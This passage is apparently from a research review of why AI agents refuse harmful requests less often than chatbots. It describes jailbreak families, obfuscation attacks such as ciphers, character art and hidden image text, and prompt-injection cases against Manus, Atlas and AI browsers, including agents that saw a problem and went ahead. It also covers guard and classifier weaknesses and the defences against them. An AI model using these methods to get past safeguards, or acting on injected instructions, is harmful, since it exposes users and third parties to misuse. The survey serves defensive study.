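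Gupta and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the system prompt and measuring how often a request that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. If a pull towards the task were the main cause, a prompt that encourages tool use should raise that share. It did in two of the five models, from 25% to 49% in Mistral-7B and from 8% to 18% in Command R7B. In the other three the share fell, from 37% to 25% in Llama 3.1 70B and by five percentage points in both Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B. Reminders about safety lowered the share in all five, from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B. So competition between helpfulness and safety probably plays some part, but its strength varies a lot from model to model.

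### The refusal direction

Researchers can also look inside open-weight models. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over a set of harmful instructions and over a set of harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the *refusal direction*:

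r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), and r̂ = r / ‖r‖

For a new request with internal state x, the refusal signal is x · r̂, which measures how far the state lies along this direction. The researchers removed the signal by replacing x with x − (x · r̂) r̂ throughout the model, and strengthened it by adding r at one layer. In 13 chat models, removing the signal made the models comply with harmful instructions they had refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

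Gupta and colleagues looked for this direction in five models and asked whether it also controls tool calls. Adding tools weakened the signal in every model except Llama 3.1 70B. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. They measured how well it did so by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

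A signal can predict an outcome without causing it, so they also reset the signal in each tool run to its value for the matching chat request and counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

| Model | AUC | Unsafe calls reversed by restoring the signal | Reversed because the model made no call | Refusal in chat, before and after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.81 | 24% | 15% | 78% → 94% |
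| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 20% | 13% | 49% → 33% |
| Command R7B | 0.77 | 34% | 29% | 68% → 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 90% | 87% | 66% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 13% | 9% | 71% → 59% |

Restoring the weakened signal reversed nearly all the unsafe calls only in Gemma, which had made them on just 13% of 300 prompts. Most unsafe calls remained in the other four models, so the weakened signal is probably not the whole cause. The reversals also came mainly from the model making no call at all, and 80–96% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. Strengthening the signal further supports this, because in Mistral and Llama the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87–90% of the calls on harmless requests.

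In the table's last column, removing the refusal direction raised refusal in Qwen and Gemma, the opposite of what Arditi and colleagues found in their models. Removal also cut Qwen's unsafe tool calls from 46% of prompts to 23.5%. One possible reason is that the measured directions did not isolate refusal, since a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones need not be the one that triggers refusal. Arditi and colleagues chose directions whose removal changed little else about the model, but of the five directions that Gupta and colleagues used, only Command R7B's passed that check. In Gemma, removing the original direction produced garbled text, so the 100% in the table comes from a corrected version.

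The weakened signal is therefore at most a partial cause. Gupta and colleagues note that refusal may also depend on other directions, layers or positions in the text, which their intervention did not change. They also cannot tell how much of the remaining failure comes from the tools themselves, because the wording changed too.

### A higher bar for refusal

Rodríguez and colleagues, who did keep the wording of the task fixed, explain the same gap differently. They used each model's internal state to estimate how strongly it represented a request as harmful, once in chat and once with tools. The models kept this information across settings, since a direction in the internal state learned in one setting still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other, with AUC values from 0.73 to 0.94.

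They then compared requests with similar harm readings. In chat, the models refused almost regardless of the reading. With tools, they mostly refused only above a certain level, which was higher than the chat threshold in all eight models. The gap was widest for the third of harmful requests with the lowest readings, which the models refused 43 to 98 percentage points less often with tools. This suggests that a request must be more blatantly harmful for a model with tools to refuse it.

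The comparison assumes that a given reading means the same thing in chat and with tools, which is uncertain. The harm directions for the two settings differed noticeably, with a similarity of 0.22 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical. Gupta and colleagues found a similarity of 0.21 in Llama 3.1 70B, which may be why the chat signal did not fall in that model. Rodríguez and colleagues also disabled selected groups of neurons and found that the two settings rely on partly different ones. Refusal in chat and refusal with tools therefore seem to be related but not identical mechanisms.

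### Long contexts and the format of tool descriptions

Refusal training on short conversations might also fail simply because an agent reads much more text. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tool Specifications Matter* on three small open-weight models, using 400 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless version. In Llama 3.1 8B, turning the chatbot into an agent cut refusal from 58% to 3%. They then added the parts of the agent's prompt one at a time and measured how well the refusal direction from chat still separated the pairs.

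For Llama, the AUC was 0.927 in plain chat, 0.933 with a description of the agent's role, 0.891 with instructions for using tools and 0.740 once the tool descriptions were in place. When Pan and colleagues instead padded the chat to the same length with harmless text, the AUC stayed at 0.916. The other two models showed the same pattern. Length alone therefore explains little of the drop, which agrees with the earlier browser-agent test, where a long web page weakened refusal in only one model. Neither experiment covers a trajectory of dozens of steps. But in five of the models that Shayegani and colleagues tested, blind goal-directedness appeared on average by the third step, so an agent can go wrong without a long trajectory.

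The tool descriptions mattered because of their format. Developers usually describe tools in a *schema*, a structured form with fixed fields for each tool's name, purpose and inputs. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the same information as plain text, Llama's AUC recovered to 0.885. When they kept the schema but replaced its meaningful words with nonsense, the AUC reached only 0.776. They also calculated the average internal change that the schema produced. Subtracting it while the model was running raised refusal of harmful requests from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%, though a stronger correction mostly produced unreadable output. This is good evidence that the format contributes to the failure to refuse in Llama 3.1 8B, the only model they tried the intervention on.

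The effect may be smaller in commercial models. Pan and colleagues asked four models to judge each request before acting on it, with the tools described either in a schema or in plain text. Switching from the schema to plain text raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 6.2% to 72.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 36.9% to 73.3% in Qwen3-8B. In Gemini 3.1 Flash the rate rose only from 70.5% to 79.5%, and in GPT-5.4 mini it fell from 66.4% to 57.4%.

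Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use pairs the schema with taking action so often that the format becomes a cue to act. This is plausible but untested, because they did not alter any model's training. Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell whether the gap comes from pretraining, instruction training, safety training or training in tool use. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their safety data includes tools, and giving both the same harmful requests in chat and in agent tasks. Anthropic's experiment with unused tool definitions came close to this design, but its published results cover blackmail and similar scenarios, not harmful requests from users.

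## Which chat jailbreaks also work on agents?

Several families of chat jailbreak also work on agents, but some work better than others. In a 2024 experiment on browser agents, harmful requests reworded by hand succeeded far more often than requests with a fixed string of text attached. Similarly, in 2026 tests of chat models, attacks that changed a request's apparent purpose or format did much better than attacks that only garbled its wording. Few tests compare these families on current agents, so the evidence about recent models comes mostly from chat.

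### What each family exploits

A *false pretext* gives the model a reason to treat a harmful request as acceptable. The user may claim to be an authorised tester, present the request as part of a story, or tell the model to play a character who has no rules. This exploits the fact that the model is trained to follow instructions and usually can't check what the user says. An agent has slightly more evidence, because it can see the website or desktop it is working in. But developers do run agents on imitation websites and test machines, so a claim that the environment isn't real is easy to believe.

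*Rewording* keeps the goal and changes how the request reads. A skilled attacker guesses what triggered a refusal and rewrites the request to sound like ordinary work. Mao and colleagues describe changes to a prompt's words, structure and tone, including metaphors and other indirect expressions. Rewording works because refusal depends heavily on stated intent. It may be easier against agents than chatbots, since sending an email or filling in a form looks harmless when the request doesn't give a reason.

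An *automated suffix* is a string that an attacker finds with a search algorithm and adds to the end of a request. The best-known algorithm is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It tries many small substitutions in the string and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. GCG needs access to the model's weights, so attackers run it on open-weight models and hope the string also works on commercial ones. Random search, a simpler method, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. The finished string often looks like nonsense to people, so the attack exploits patterns in the model that have little to do with meaning.

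*Falsified history* exploits a model's tendency to continue a text consistently. A model receives a conversation as one text that includes its own earlier replies, and it has no reliable way to tell whether it wrote them. An attacker who controls that text can insert replies in which the model has already agreed to help. Researchers at Anthropic described a related technique, *many-shot jailbreaking*, in 2024. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model follows the pattern.

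*Gradual escalation*, which Mao and colleagues call a jailbreak chain, spreads a request over many turns. The user starts by asking about something harmless and moves towards the restricted material through questions that each look legitimate. Each message differs only slightly from the one before it, so a model that judges only the latest message finds little to refuse. In chat, the user has to keep sending messages, but an agent takes many steps after a single instruction, so a harmful task can be split across those steps instead.

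### Four attacks on eight browser agents

Kumar and colleagues tested three of these families on the BrowserART agents, using four attacks:

- A fixed prefix told the agent that it was in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and could therefore do anything.
- A GCG suffix came from earlier work on smaller models.
- A random-search suffix had already succeeded against GPT-4.
- Some of the researchers rewrote the requests by hand.

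The prefix and the two suffixes were the same for all 100 behaviours. The researchers changed only the user's request, not the agent framework's instructions. They limited each agent to ten steps and turned off Gemini's safety filter.

The researchers attacked only the behaviours that an agent had refused when asked directly, and added any new successes to the original ones, so the rate after an attack can't be lower than the rate for direct requests. For example, o1-preview attempted 13 of the 100 behaviours on direct request, and human rewriting succeeded on 50 of the other 87, which gives the 63% in the table. The last column counts a behaviour if the direct request or any of the four attacks succeeded.

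| Browser agent | Direct request | Fixed prefix | GCG suffix | Random-search suffix | Human rewriting | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 13% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 63% | 66% |
| o1-mini | 24% | 25% | 35% | 30% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 94% | 89% | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 95% | 85% | 74% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 11% | 14% | 12% | 40% | 41% |
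| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 37% | 30% | 22% | 70% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 25% | 48% | 35% | 27% | 65% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 12% | 17% | 23% | 73% | 75% |

Because the agents started from such different rates, the attacks are easier to compare by the share of refusals each one overcame. Across the eight agents, there were 554 cases in which an agent did not attempt a behaviour on direct request. Human rewriting succeeded in 346 of them (62%), compared with 17% for the fixed prefix, 14% for the GCG suffix and 8% for the random-search suffix. Human rewriting raised the attempt rate of even the most resistant agent, Claude 3 Opus, from 11% to 40%.

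The prefix overcame more than three quarters of the refusals in GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, but almost none in o1-mini and Llama 3.1 and none in Claude 3 Opus. A likely reason is that only some developers had trained their models against well-known pretexts of this kind, though the experiment can't confirm it. The claim in the prefix was also partly true, since most of the websites were imitations. An agent that believed it may have been reading the evidence correctly, and the same claim might be less effective on a real website.

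The comparison between human and automated attacks is not quite fair. The human rewriters could adapt each request, whereas each automated attack used one string for every request, and Kumar and colleagues note that more computing power might have produced better strings. The table is good evidence that a reused suffix does little against an agent, but weak evidence about automated attacks tailored to each request.

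Small differences in the table also mean little. The researchers did not retry the plain request as a control, so a behaviour that an agent would have attempted anyway on a second try counts as a success for the attack. When they checked the judge, GPT-4o, by hand, they found some errors in both directions but thought them too few to change the main result. Noise could easily explain an increase of one or two points, such as the prefix's effect on Llama 3.1, but not the increases of 24 to 63 points from human rewriting.

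The last column is only one to nine points higher than the one for human rewriting, so a skilled person achieved most of what the automated attacks did.

The results cover these attacks only on the browser agents. They show that methods developed for chatbots also work on agents, but not whether those methods work better on agents than in chat. The experiment did not test falsified history or gradual escalation.

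### Which families still work in chat

The broadest recent comparison of attack families is a chat test, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026). MLCommons is a consortium that publishes standard tests for AI systems. The researchers tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. They sent each model 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, in plain form and again with known jailbreak techniques applied. Each test was a single message and a single reply, with no tools.

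Their main measure is the *resilience gap*, the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share of safe replies under attack:

resilience gap = safe(plain) − safe(attacked)

Under attack, the average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The average increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies that it was close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than when asked plainly.

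Attacks based on role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that used wrappers and schemas to put the request into a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for the other categories (encoding, instructions to override the rules, and two kinds of small change to the text) were between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the 11.08% for plain requests. Maple and colleagues conclude that a legitimate-looking frame or a structured container works better than changing the surface of the request. They add that low rates for encoded requests may mean that some models couldn't decode them.

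The result for wrappers and schemas could matter for agents, because an agent handles structured text at every step. Pan and colleagues found that describing tools in a schema weakened refusal in small open-weight models. A schema in a chat prompt may have a similar effect, but this is a guess, since neither group tested the other's setting.

Attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies most for the kinds of harm where models refused plain requests most reliably. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. For sexual content, which had the highest rate on plain requests, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. A very low rate on plain requests is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist a jailbreak.

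The negative gaps are harder to interpret. Maple and colleagues suggest three explanations: the models didn't understand the transformed request, the judge didn't understand the reply, or the models refused the request because they recognised it as a jailbreak. The last would be a real but narrow defence. A model trained to spot typical jailbreaks may still comply with a plausible request that doesn't look like one, which is what the human rewriters in BrowserART were trying to write.

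The judging was weak. A group of language models classified the replies, and when the researchers checked it against 859 replies labelled by people, it had wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged 37.9% of replies even if all were safe, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The labelled replies must have been harder to judge than typical ones, so the error rates can't be used to correct the results. Errors may also be more common for replies written as stories or in unusual formats. That could explain some of the lead of role-play and wrappers, but probably not all of it, since the lead is about 18 points or more.

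The benchmark leaves several gaps:

- It has no closed commercial models, partly because their terms of service may forbid this kind of testing.
- It has no result for the category called content framing and deception, which sounds closest to false pretexts, because the judge couldn't handle the attack chosen for it.
- It has no attacks that unfold over several turns.
- Some attacks fell short of the success rates in their original papers, which Maple and colleagues put down partly to newer models and partly to looser definitions of success in the earlier work.

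### Putting words in the model's mouth

Anthropic's system cards distinguish two ways to falsify a model's conversation history. In *partial-turn prefilling*, the attacker writes the opening of the model's next reply and the model finishes it. In *full-turn prefilling*, the attacker inserts complete earlier replies that the model never gave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes partial-turn prefilling as the more powerful of the two. It probably works for the same reason as an instruction to begin agreeably, except that the attacker writes the opening and doesn't rely on the model to comply.

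Earlier Claude models allowed partial prefilling, which had legitimate uses for developers, such as forcing a reply to start in a particular format. Anthropic removed it from the public interface with Opus 4.6 but kept it for the auditor in its safety tests because it helped draw out information about the model. For many measures, Anthropic told the grading model to ignore behaviour that followed a partial prefill, since outside users could no longer use one.

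Unlike refusal training, this defence stops attackers from supplying a false beginning, without making the model any better at resisting one. It protects only models that a company hosts itself, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls all the text the model receives, including the start of its reply.

Full-turn prefilling is harder to remove, because applications normally have to send the model its earlier replies to continue a conversation. Anthropic therefore measures it separately. Its auditor inserts harmful replies as if the model had written them, and a grader scores how badly the model behaves afterwards. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to prefilling.

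Agents may offer more ways to carry out this attack, because their history also contains tool calls and results. A forged record could show that the model had already opened an account or gained someone's permission. People who run the agent framework themselves can edit this history, but people using a finished browser agent usually can't.

### Rewording, pretexts and escalation in 2026

Rewording a request to get past a model's refusals no longer takes a skilled person. After its main audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic let automated investigators choose their own lines of inquiry. It ran twenty at a time for about fifty rounds, and after each round a model used their findings to propose twenty new directions. Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests to make controlled drugs, but it occasionally complied when an investigator put the same request in chemical notation or as an advanced exam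 question. In one case, it identified the product as fentanyl in its reasoning and still gave detailed guidance. Some of the agents that Shayegani and colleagues studied also recognised a problem and went ahead anyway.

Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 complied with harmful requests more often when extended reasoning was off or the effort setting was low. Developers have reason to choose these settings for agents because each step of a long task adds time and expense. A jailbreak test run at high effort may therefore overstate how well the same agent would resist jailbreaks on cheaper settings.

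Companies often judge jailbreaks by severity, which makes their reports hard to compare with research results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" in cybersecurity testing. The company had also set its safeguards to block more than it would otherwise have liked, as a margin against jailbreaks. A less serious jailbreak could still exist, and would count as a success in a study such as BrowserART. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its release in June 2026, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

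Fictional pretexts still seem to work on some browser agents. In June 2026, the security firm LayerX reported that, by presenting the task as a game, it had got six AI browsers and plugins to copy a user's login details and send them to an attacker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. LayerX, which sells protection for such browsers, says OpenAI fixed the problem, a patch by Anthropic failed, Perplexity closed the report and three other companies did not respond.

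The victim in that test was the user, so it was a prompt injection that used a jailbreaking method. A hostile user could try the same pretext directly, but the test doesn't show how often that would succeed.

Telling a model like Claude Opus 4.6 that it is only being tested might make it slightly more careful, the opposite of what the BrowserART prefix did to GPT-4o. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use, even when it doesn't say so, and experiments on the model's internal state suggested that this awareness modestly reduces its cooperation with misuse. Telling a model that it is being tested is not the same as telling it that its actions have no consequences, since it can believe the second without believing that anyone is grading it. No study here tests the two claims separately.

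The results for gradual escalation are mixed. In multi-turn tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than before in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. A person might also ask a browser agent to carry out surveillance or influence operations, by searching for someone or posting from many accounts. But the tests were conversations, so they don't show how well the same escalation would work on an agent.

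The closest recent evidence on agents comes from Gupta and colleagues, who found that pressure and jailbreak-style framing led Qwen3-14B to make more unsafe tool calls. But plain requests with tools had already overcome about half of its refusals, and in BrowserART, GPT-4o attempted most of the harmful behaviours before anyone tried a jailbreak. Jailbreaks matter more for models that refuse most direct requests, such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose failure rate rose from 10% to 73% when people reworded the requests.

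## How do encoding and hidden text get past a guardrail?

Obfuscation works when a safeguard and the model behind it interpret the same input differently. Suppose a company is planning a surprise picnic and installs a filter to keep its office assistant from discussing it. The filter blocks any message containing the word "picnic", so it stops "When is the picnic?" but lets through "When is the piknik?", even though the model understands both. Blocking "piknik" as well wouldn't catch the same question in Japanese or in a photograph of a handwritten note.

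Guard models are classifiers rather than word lists, but they have a similar weakness. They judge the form of a request, not its meaning, which *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the *decode gap*. The guards it tested blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text, but only 43.4% of the same requests rewritten as code. Researchers' own scoring scripts can fail in the same way. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) counted refusals using a list of phrases with only straight apostrophes, so it recorded at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

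An obfuscated request does harm only if the guard misses its meaning and the model understands it and complies. The guard may recognise an encoding that is too simple, and the model can't read one that is too difficult. A model that decodes the request may still refuse, but refusal is less likely if safety training didn't cover that form of text, a problem known as mismatched generalisation.

### The main kinds

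| Kind | What a text check receives | What the model needs to recover the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and encodings | Apparently random letters and symbols | Knowledge of the scheme, or a tool that decodes it |
| Languages thinly covered by safety training | An ordinary sentence in a language the check handles badly | A working knowledge of the language |
| Altered spelling | Words with missing vowels, swapped characters or look-alike letters from another alphabet | The ability to read past typing errors |
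| Character art | Rows of symbols arranged in the shape of letters | The ability to see the shapes, or to guess the word from the sentence |
| Text inside images | A harmless caption, or nothing | The ability to read images |
| Obscured code | What looks like a programming task | The ability to follow the code, or to run it |

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, separates altered spelling, which a person can still read, from encodings and other scripts. A person reviewing a provider's logs would notice a misspelled request but might skip over an encoded one.

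### ArtPrompt, an attack from 2024

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed ArtPrompt, an attack that finds the words in a request that are likely to trigger a refusal, draws them with keyboard characters and leaves the rest in plain English. They sent 50 harmful requests to five models, had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and counted only the 5s as successes.

With a free choice of fonts, ArtPrompt succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 1% for direct requests and 28% for the best of four other attacks. Its success rate was 78% against GPT-3.5, 76% against Gemini, 52% against Claude 2, 32% against GPT-4 and 20% against Llama 2. With only the best font, the average was 36%. Some of the difference between 36% and 52% probably comes from having more attempts.

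The models could barely read the art. GPT-4, which did best on a separate reading test, identified only 25% of single characters and 3% of sequences of two to four characters. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model guesses the missing word from the rest of the sentence, while its trouble reading the art keeps the word from triggering a refusal. To test this, they trained GPT-3.5 to read character art, which raised its accuracy from 10% to 72%. The share of replies with the highest harm rating fell from 72% to 64%, but on 50 requests that is a drop from 36 to 32, which is too small to confirm the explanation.

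Later models still read character art poorly. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) proposes using it to tell people from bots. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored highest, with an average character similarity of 39% on art given as text and 55% on art given as an image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19% on the text version. These scores don't show whether ArtPrompt would still work, since it never depended on the model reading the art accurately.

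### How newer models fare

Fixed obfuscation now fails against most models, but weak and strong models seem to resist it for different reasons. Weak models often can't read the request. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested two standard encodings and the removal of all vowels on five small open-weight models, and the average success rate was 1.3%. Vowel removal, which leaves the text easiest to read, succeeded most often, at 3.5% on average and 9% on Llama 3 8B. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that no model it tested could decode one of the two encodings, and that Llama 3.1 8B could decode neither.

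Niloy and Rahaman report a much higher figure. In their tests of seven small models, obfuscated requests produced harmful or partly harmful replies 62.3% of the time, more than any other kind of attack. But only 7.1% of the replies were plainly harmful. Phi-4, one of the seven models, judged the replies, and Niloy and Rahaman have not yet properly checked its judgments against human labels. A first check by a non-expert found much less harm. The 7.1% figure is closer to the other results and is probably the better guide.

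Stronger models can read many more encodings, but they usually refuse harmful requests written in them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) applied six fixed disguises to each of 7,826 harmful requests, for 46,956 attempts on each model. The disguises included encodings, ciphers, role-play and other framing. An attempt succeeded if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful. There were 80 successes against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%), so the disguises worked on at most about 1% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. An automated attacker that rewrote its prompts after seeing the replies succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively.

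A model's reading ability matters because an attack is of little use if the model spends all its effort on decoding. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Anthropic by comparing scores on science questions with and without each of 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost 7.7%. The larger models lost less partly because they could decode ciphers that Haiku could not.

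They also tested how often the jailbreaks got past Anthropic's classifier, which scores the request and the reply together. Most ciphers almost never got past it. The most complex ones did 52–92% of the time, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third. The tests used only 25 harmful prompts, all in biology, an area Anthropic guards closely, so the classifier may do worse on other topics.

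This trade-off may get worse for defenders as models improve. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that some newer models could follow ciphers that older ones garbled, that classifiers missed the encrypted text, and that models refused more reliably when they first reasoned in plain text.

### What changes when the model can act

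An agent can write and run a program to decode text instead of decoding it unaided. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes language models with the right tools as particularly effective at working out what obscured software does. Savchenko's *AI Agents defeat obfuscated JavaScript in 10 minutes* reports that an agent recovered readable code from two commercial and open demonstrations of code-hiding products in 10 and 20 minutes, largely because it could run the code. Both sources involved legitimate tasks and neither tested refusal, but they suggest that an agent's tools remove much of the protection that weak models get from being unable to read an encoding.

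Tools also let an agent act on hidden content before it recognises the attack. In 2026, researchers at Salt Labs hid encoded content in an email that the agent Manus could read, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus had flagged a plainly worded attack, but it ran this content as code while trying to decode it, and warned the owner only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it has since been fixed.

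This was a prompt injection, but a hostile user could exploit the same sequence. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* describes a technique from the security firm Adversa AI in which instructions stay encrypted until the assistant's execution environment decrypts them. Adversa told The Hacker News that it had tried the attack 20 times since June 2026 and succeeded 40% of the time, or about eight times. The firm says that xAI, which makes Grok, did not reply to its reports, and that Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. Because there were few attempts and Adversa counted the successes itself, the results show that the attack can work but not how often it would.

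Decoding with a tool can also help the safeguards. If an agent's program prints the decoded text, the model receives it in plain language, which gives refusal training and any classifier on tool results a second chance to stop the task. That chance is lost if the same program decodes the content and acts on it.

Text in a screenshot can also get past a guardrail. An agent that works from the screen reads the text as part of an image, so a guard that accepts only text never receives it. Zhang and colleagues put harmful requests into images with a harmless placeholder as the accompanying text, and the text-only guards blocked none of them. Simon Willison, who writes about the security of language models, describes work by the browser company Brave on screenshots containing text that people can't see but AI browsers can read. The security firm Trail of Bits has shown that attackers can exploit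 the way AI products scale images down before a model reads them, so the model may receive a different picture from the one the user sees.

Language gaps matter on live websites too. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* (August 2026) describes how the security firm Zenity tested Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. Hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. Zenity's researchers said Atlas's filters caught only threats in English. The researchers also mixed the hidden instructions with the user's real ones and told the agent the contacts were fake, so the test doesn't show how much the language gap contributed. OpenAI says it has strengthened Atlas's protections since Zenity reported the problem in January.

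Finally, the harmful content may appear only in the details of an action. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, GPT-5.2 masked Social Security numbers in its replies but not in its tool calls, which a check on the conversation would miss. Filters on the data an agent handles can also fail. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that specially formatted text got past the filters meant to stop Meta's Muse agent from seeing one-time passcodes in email. Meta paid the finder $90,000 and says it has corrected the weakness.

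### Decoding before checking

The obvious remedy is to convert the input back into plain language before the guard checks it. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, about a guard for AI browsers, recommends this along with other layers of protection. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this conversion helps.

Their system asks the protected model to copy out any text in an image and then restate the request plainly without answering it. The guard checks the restated version, and if that passes, the model answers the original. Using the same model to restate and answer the request makes sense because the guard then judges roughly what the model would have understood.

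They tested this with five guards and eleven attacks, five of which disguised text and six of which put it in images. An attacker can choose whichever attack works, so a request counts as broken if any of the eleven succeeds:

attack success rate = (1/|B|) Σ_b max_a s_a(b)

Here B is the set of harmful requests, and s_a(b) is 1 if attack a succeeds on request b and 0 otherwise. With the best single guard, the average attack succeeded 17–20% of the time, but at least one attack succeeded on 66% of the requests to one model and 82% of those to the other.

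The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model that reads images. With no guard, the attacks succeeded on 89% of the harmful requests, and the model refused 26% of the harmless ones. "Recheck" means the guard also reads the undecoded text.

| Guard model | Attack success: guard alone | With decoding | With decoding and recheck | Harmless requests refused: guard alone | With decoding | With decoding and recheck |
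|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48% | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49% | 62% | 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 44% | 47% | 62% |

Decoding worked well against individual attacks. Text-only guards went from blocking none of the requests in images to blocking 67–90%. But attackers could switch to a method that decoding handled badly, so their overall success rate fell much less, and against Llama Guard 3 it rose.

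Obscured code was the main weak point. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of the code-wrapped requests in their original form but only 21% after decoding, apparently because the plain restatement lost whatever had triggered the block. Text scattered across an image was also a problem because a short restatement often failed to reassemble it. Guards blocked 29% of these requests after decoding and 84% when they also received the full transcription.

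The recheck helped every guard, but most of them then refused many more harmless requests. Every combination that Zhang and colleagues measured let more than 40% of attacks succeed or refused at least 70% of harmless requests. The guards would probably refuse fewer harmless requests in ordinary use, because the ones in the study came from a benchmark designed to provoke over-refusal. The results come from two small models and 100 harmful requests, and the guards checked only the input. A check on the reply or the action might have caught some of the attacks that got through.

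Decoding also does nothing against attacks that don't hide the request. Zhu and colleagues tested one that leaves the question in plain words and adds an optimised string before it. It evaded Anthropic's classifier 92–100% of the time with almost no loss of performance. If the decoding step relies on the model alone but the agent can later run a program, the agent may recover content that the earlier check could not. To close that gap, a developer would have to give the checking stage the same tools or check the content again after the agent decodes it.

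Another approach is to look inside the model for signs of what it has understood. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal state. The probes could detect harmful meaning there when the model could read the cipher, but did no better than chance when it couldn't. A probe therefore detects a harmful request only when the model understands it, which is when detection matters. But probes need access to the model's internals, and they will miss content that a program decodes and runs without the model reading it.

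### Checking the action

However the request was disguised, the computer must eventually receive a command it can carry out. A check at that point can test whether the agent is about to send files to an unknown address or delete a folder, regardless of which cipher the attacker used. Shahriar and colleagues found that most defences for agents still act before the model does its work, and only a minority monitor afterwards.

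Zenity's test of Atlas shows both the value and the limits of such a check. The agent put a tablet in the cart of a signed-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to buy the tablet, and Rufus did. The check did not cover a purchase that another system made on Atlas's behalf.

If an agent asks to run a script that contains encoded content, the action check has the same decoding problem as the input check. A developer can limit the damage from a missed instruction by running the script in an isolated environment with no network access or private files.

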